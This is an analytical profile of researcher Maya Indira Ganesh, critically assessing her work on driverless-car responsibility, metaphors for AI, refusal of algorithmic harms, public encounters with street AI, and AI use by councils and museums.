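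This is one of the most convincing parts of the thesis, but it relies on other people's research. Ganesh's interviewees were experts and Tesla owners, and she described them all as people in positions of power. In Mumbai and Nairobi she had learned a lot by asking people about their own lives. Interviews with image labellers could have shown whether they saw themselves as exploited and what they knew about the cars they were helping to train.

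### Taxis without drivers

In 2017, Ganesh wrote that a "fully autonomous consumer vehicle" was unlikely for at least ten years. A driverless taxi service does not refute that forecast, which runs until 2027 and concerns cars that people can buy. Her thesis's description of the driverless car as "still speculative" is easier to dispute, because she mentioned in a footnote that Waymo, Google's driverless car project, had already opened a taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. In her conclusion, she expected driverless cars to appear in restricted places, such as airports and large campuses, and as taxis.

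A taxi confined to one city falls short of level 5, which requires a car to cope with any road a human could. She could reply on that basis that the taxi is not fully autonomous, but it would be odd for her to rely on a scale she had criticised as misleading. For a passenger in Phoenix, it matters more whether anyone is driving than whether the car could manage a snowstorm in Michigan.

Of Ganesh's arguments, her account of the handover depends most on cars still needing a human to take over. It applies to anyone using Autopilot, but a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat has no driver who could take over too late and be taken to court for it. Responsibility should then shift towards the company. In 2017 Ganesh had cited a similar prediction, that insurers would come to cover technical faults, as they do for airlines and cruise ships. Her complaint that ethicists were treating an imagined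 future as certain also loses force once driverless cars carry passengers. Her doubts about the Trolley Problem are unaffected, because they concern how crashes happen.

The argument about hidden labour also applies to cars with no driver, which depend even more on recognising what is around them, and so on the people who label their images. One transport researcher told Ganesh that when a car was unsure what it was seeing, a fast connection could "patch in crowd workers from Pakistan or wherever" to decide. The human would then be at a screen thousands of miles away instead of in the front seat. If that worker made a mistake, the company would again have someone badly paid and easy to blame.

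Ganesh's practical proposals also remain sound without the forecast. She wanted stricter rules for testing on public roads and insurance and legal protection for test drivers. She also wanted carmakers to take responsibility for how their suppliers develop computer vision. She did not work out how a court should divide liability between a carmaker, a software supplier and a remote worker, the question that driverless taxis make most urgent.

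## What does she do at Cambridge, and what has she said about AI there?

Ganesh began teaching at Cambridge in October 2021, co-directing a new Master of Studies (MSt) in AI Ethics and Society. CFI ran the course jointly with the Institute of Continuing Education, the university's department for adult and part-time students.

She also studied how people teach AI ethics. A Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health profile from about 2022, *Maya Indira Ganesh, DPHIL*, describes this work as a "formative evaluation", meaning one that teachers carry out while they can still improve a course. According to an older Cambridge biography, she was interested in how such teaching connects theory with practice. Making that connection is a problem for a course like this, because a student who can explain three theories of fairness may still not know what to do when an employer wants to buy a biased hiring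 tool. Both profiles describe research in progress and give no findings. In her TARSHI interview, Ganesh said that much of her research and teaching was an attempt to build a "padded room" where people could take in how complicated these systems are.

She left the teaching post on 1 July 2024 but stayed at CFI as an associate director and senior research fellow, according to *Dr Maya Indira Ganesh*, a profile from CSaP, a Cambridge policy centre. A biography from ARROW, an Asia-Pacific reproductive rights organisation on whose board she has served, describes her research at CFI as a study of how people, places and organisations interact with the design of technology. She has mostly studied AI through the officials who buy it and the people who walk past it.

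### A dictionary of AI

Ganesh began thinking about AI this way before she came to Cambridge. As a junior fellow of the Berggruen Institute, she planned a project to collect and analyse the main metaphors people use for AI. In April 2020 she introduced *A Is for Another*, an online dictionary about what "intelligence", "human" and "machine" mean in different cultures, sciences and kinds of art.

In her introduction, which Donestech's *A Is For Another* reproduces, she argued that what counts as intelligence keeps changing. People once considered a computer intelligent because it beat the best chess player in the world, and now it has to drive a car or respond to a facial expression. (She dated the chess victory to 1987, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.) She also thought that metaphors affect what people build and how governments regulate it. Someone who pictures AI as a child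 will probably think about its upbringing, while someone who calls data "the new oil" will think about who owns it. Ganesh wrote that such metaphors "determine" how a technology develops, which is too strong, since money and accidents matter too.

The site has no search box, because people need to know what they are looking for before they can search. Visitors can read the entries one by one in a grid, or follow a map of coloured bubbles that links references by theme. Ganesh compared the grid to swimming in a pool and the map to swimming in the ocean. She admitted that some of the connections were weak, and said that the dictionary does not explain how machine learning works or how to design it. The dictionary is good at getting readers to question their assumptions about AI, but it gives little help in deciding which picture of AI is more accurate.

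She was still finishing her doctorate when the University of Cambridge gave her a research award to expand the dictionary. The award came from a seminar on the history of AI, and TARSHI dates it to 2021. She planned to hold online workshops with students, activists and artists, and to add material on Indigenous ideas of knowledge, as well as work from the Caribbean and parts of Asia.

She returned to metaphors in "Between metaphor and meaning", a 2022 magazine article. HOLO, a magazine about art and technology, quoted a passage in which she criticised calling AI a "black box". The metaphor implies that the obvious remedy is to make the algorithm explainable. Ganesh thought that this let the institutions that create and maintain the algorithm avoid explaining themselves. She was right that the metaphor directs attention to the algorithm, but people can demand both kinds of explanation. Someone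 whose council has wrongly stopped their benefits may need to know how the software reached its result and why the council bought it.

### When to refuse

In 2022, Ganesh and Emanuel Moss published *Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms*, about what happens after people show that an algorithm has harmed them. They argued that the complaint most often "filters up" to a large technology company, which turns it into a design change. They examined three cases in which marginalised groups had documented harm, and found that companies took some harms more seriously than others. As an alternative, they described refusal, which starts by asking whether the technology should be there at all. They drew on feminist organising, decolonial thought and "New-Luddism".

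*Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms* (Wright, 2022), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, retells one of their examples. Starbucks's automatic scheduler, Kronos, gave a single mother a shift at 8 am, so she had to get up at five for a three-hour journey to her childcare and then to work. A better scheduler could have given her a later shift, but she would still have lived far from both places, so fixing the software would have solved only part of the problem.

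Wright presents resistance as something technology companies do. Ganesh and Moss describe it more broadly, including activists and researchers whose demands the companies then absorb. This makes the article more interesting, because it warns campaigners that they can lose the larger argument even if they win a technical change.

The Starbucks case also counts against them. A rule against early shifts for parents with long journeys would have helped this woman within a week, while affordable housing near a nursery might take ten years. It is also not clear how she could refuse the scheduler, since a barista who does so may lose her job. The small acts of refusal that Wright quotes from the article, such as keeping private life offline and using an anonymous account to talk to a few trusted friends, are options for someone who uses social media in their free time. Organising with other baristas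 would be more useful to her, and the article's references to feminist organising and Luddism at least suggest this.

Ganesh has since told TARSHI that a clean exit from digital systems is a "fantasy", and that some people, such as delivery workers whose jobs an app controls, cannot leave at all. She recommended a kind of permanent ambivalence, in which people keep using these systems without ever fully accepting them. This is more realistic than refusal, but it would not change those workers' conditions.

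### AI in the street

Ganesh's doctoral research relied mainly on experts. In *AI in the Street*, a project that ran from February to September 2024, she returned to asking people about the technology around them. The University of Warwick led the project, working with teams at Cambridge, Edinburgh and King's College London and the non-profit Careful Industries. The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary people could notice the AI in their streets, and what say they could have in it.

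They set up five "observatories", in Cambridge, Coventry, Edinburgh, London and the Australian city of Logan. In most of them, researchers walked the streets or drew maps with small groups of people. In Edinburgh they also put a large black box with a screen on the pavement and asked passers-by to write replies on cards. The Logan team collected residents' stories about delivery drones and made a documentary.

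*Reciprocity Deficits* (Taylor, Marres and colleagues, 2025), which Ganesh co-wrote with 14 others, reported the results. People found the AI very hard to see. On a Coventry road equipped for testing automated vehicles, residents could point to boxes high on the lampposts but had little to say about them. "It is not designed for me," one of them said of the equipment. A woman in Edinburgh said that if someone attacked her at a bus stop with a camera, nobody would be watching to send help, and the recording would only matter afterwards.

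Many people in Logan were pleased at first that Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, chose their fairly poor city for a trial. They ordered coffee and food by drone. After the trial, Wing switched to exclusive deals with big chains, and small local shops disappeared from its service. An older couple who had liked the drones said the change happened "virtually overnight".

Taylor and colleagues said these places had a "reciprocity deficit". They took the idea from Jane Jacobs, an American writer on cities, who argued in 1961 that streets stay safe and friendly because the people on them casually watch out for one another. People can see a neighbour who watches them from a window, and they can wave or ask her what happened. They can't do this with a camera on a lamppost, and they usually don't know who is looking at the pictures. Publishing an explanation of the camera's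 algorithm would do little to change that, which supports Ganesh's complaint about the black box.

Ganesh led the Cambridge observatory with Louise Hickman, a scholar of disability. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI in the street*, they planned "Access Data Walks" to assess how well the city's connected and automated transport met disabled people's needs. They worked with the Greater Cambridge Partnership, a group of local councils. On the walk, participants found a lamppost with a notice about AI cameras fixed at standing eye level, where a wheelchair user could not read it. A box nearby was in pedestrians' way. A sensor counted the people who passed, but the count did not show how they crossed the street. One council representative was more hopeful and thought such systems could help find obstacles to wheelchairs.

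The notice is a small but solid finding, since anybody can check it by sitting down. The rest of the Cambridge evidence is thinner. Taylor and colleagues list only local government representatives as participants there, so the walk can show what officials notice when asked to think about access, but not what disabled residents make of the same streets. That is a serious gap in a study of how the public encounters AI, although Hickman's expertise partly makes up for it.

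The idea of a reciprocity deficit is also very broad. Participants complained about loyalty cards, card readers and advertising, and the quarrel in Logan was about which shops Wing favoured. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that it was often unclear whether a particular device used AI. Their interviews and walks support a complaint about companies and councils that install things without asking, but do not show that AI is worse in this respect than an ordinary security camera. In her TARSHI interview, Ganesh went further and said that the lack of two-way engagement "erodes trust" in both the technology and local government. It may well do so, but the researchers did not measure changes in trust.

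The project gives a fair idea of her views on public participation. Taylor and colleagues took seriously the criticism that AI systems already depend on participation of a kind, because people supply data just by walking down the road, often without knowing it. Inviting the same people to a workshop does not necessarily give them any power. But neither the researchers nor the participants concluded that the public should stay away. A group in London imagined crossings that would respond to people with poor sight, and a charity worker in Edinburgh praised Google's translation app for helping immigrants find work.

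### Councils and museums

Ganesh presented the Cambridge findings alongside Sam Nutt of the London Office for Technology and Innovation, whose remarks appear in AI in the Street's *What can AI learn from the street?*. Nutt said councils want to use AI but struggle to get the benefits sellers promise, and that they should begin with the result they want. Ganesh's next project, *Decision-making with AI in connected places and cities* (2024 to 2026), is about this problem. The team studies how local authorities in England use AI to make decisions about things like land use, transport and water. Kwadwo Oti-Sarpong of the engineering department leads the team, which intends to produce guidance to help councils choose and use AI ethically.

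ai@cam's *Decision-making with AI* (2025), from the Cambridge initiative that funds the project, describes it at an early stage. In March 2025 the researchers were organising workshops with city planners and examining existing ethical frameworks, and had no results to report. Ramit Debnath, one of Ganesh's colleagues, hoped to show that keeping a "human in the loop" was the future of responsible AI. He used the phrase both for users who rate a chatbot's answers and for officials and residents who influence a decision, although a thumbs-up button gives someone far less control than a seat at a planning meeting. Ganesh's own work on driverless cars is a reason for caution here. The driver in Arizona was a human in the loop, and she ended up with the blame.

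The British government's AI Security Institute has supported this work since 2025. The institute lists the project under a different title, *Guiding the boots on the ground*, and names Ganesh with Brian Sheil and Jennifer Schooling, of Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin University. The project studies the "socio-technical safety" of AI in the public sector, which depends on the people and organisations using a system as well as on the system itself. Ganesh's ai@cam biography presents the institute's money as a second source of funding for the connected places project. The institute funds such research as systemic AI safety, which covers the wider risks to society from using AI, beyond what any single model can do. The grant does not indicate what Ganesh thinks about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, and she did not discuss it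 in the TARSHI interview.

Her third recent project, the AI for Cultural Heritage Hub (ArCH), has produced more concrete results, but her part in it is unclear. Cambridge University Library's *AI for Cultural Heritage Hub (ArCH)* lists her among 14 team members without describing what she did. The library leads the project, which explores whether curators and scholars with no technical training can safely use AI on their collections. The team built a secure online workspace and tried it on six problems, involving material such as old catalogue cards, labels on dried plants, and loose fragments of an Egyptian Book of the Dead.

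One of the six was a set of handwritten Victorian registers at the zoology museum. Mathew Lowe, who manages the museum's collections, described the first attempt in May 2025 as a mess. The AI read "skulls" as "shells" and made up species names to match. Lowe reported in *Releasing the knowledge we don't have time to lose* that the transcription was about 80% accurate after a colleague wrote longer and more careful instructions. He did not explain whether that meant words or whole entries. Either way, it is accurate enough for finding the right page of a register, but not for recording where an animal came from.

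The museum also has 2,900 historic letters. Lowe and a volunteer estimated that correcting an AI transcription was at least three to four times faster than typing out a letter. They based this on their impression of the work rather than a timed comparison, but it is believable. Amelie Roper, who leads ArCH, noted in ai@cam's *From Fragments to Findings* (2025) that most institutions have digitised only a fraction of what they own, so AI may give a lopsided picture of a collection even when it reads every page correctly.

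### "All about the models"

In the TARSHI interview, Ganesh accepted that computers have to make some decisions that involve values, such as how much energy a building should use. But as in her doctorate, she objected to turning morality in general into something for a machine to work out. She thought people were increasingly treating AI as a moral agent as it got better at language. Her worry makes most sense where somebody could use the machine to avoid responsibility, as when a council blames its software for a decision. It applies less well to a developer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can do that without believing the chatbot is a moral agent, and remains responsible for how it behaves.

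Some of Ganesh's colleagues have a more basic objection to her approach. She recalled peers at Cambridge asking why anyone needed to study the human or social side of AI, since it was "all about the models". A more careful version of the objection is that some failures begin inside the model, and research on the institutions around it will neither find nor fix them. The invented species names are a good example, since the museum had not misused the AI and better instructions made the output much more useful. This was the kind of technical fix that Ganesh and Moss had warned against relying on.

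Ganesh replied that her knowledge as a feminist scholar is "different from, but equal to, technical expertise", and that standing her ground is "just something that has to be done". She states her position here but doesn't really defend it. Her projects provide a better defence. Improving the cameras in Cambridge would not have moved the notice to where a wheelchair user could read it, and the museum still needs people who know the collection to check what the AI has written.
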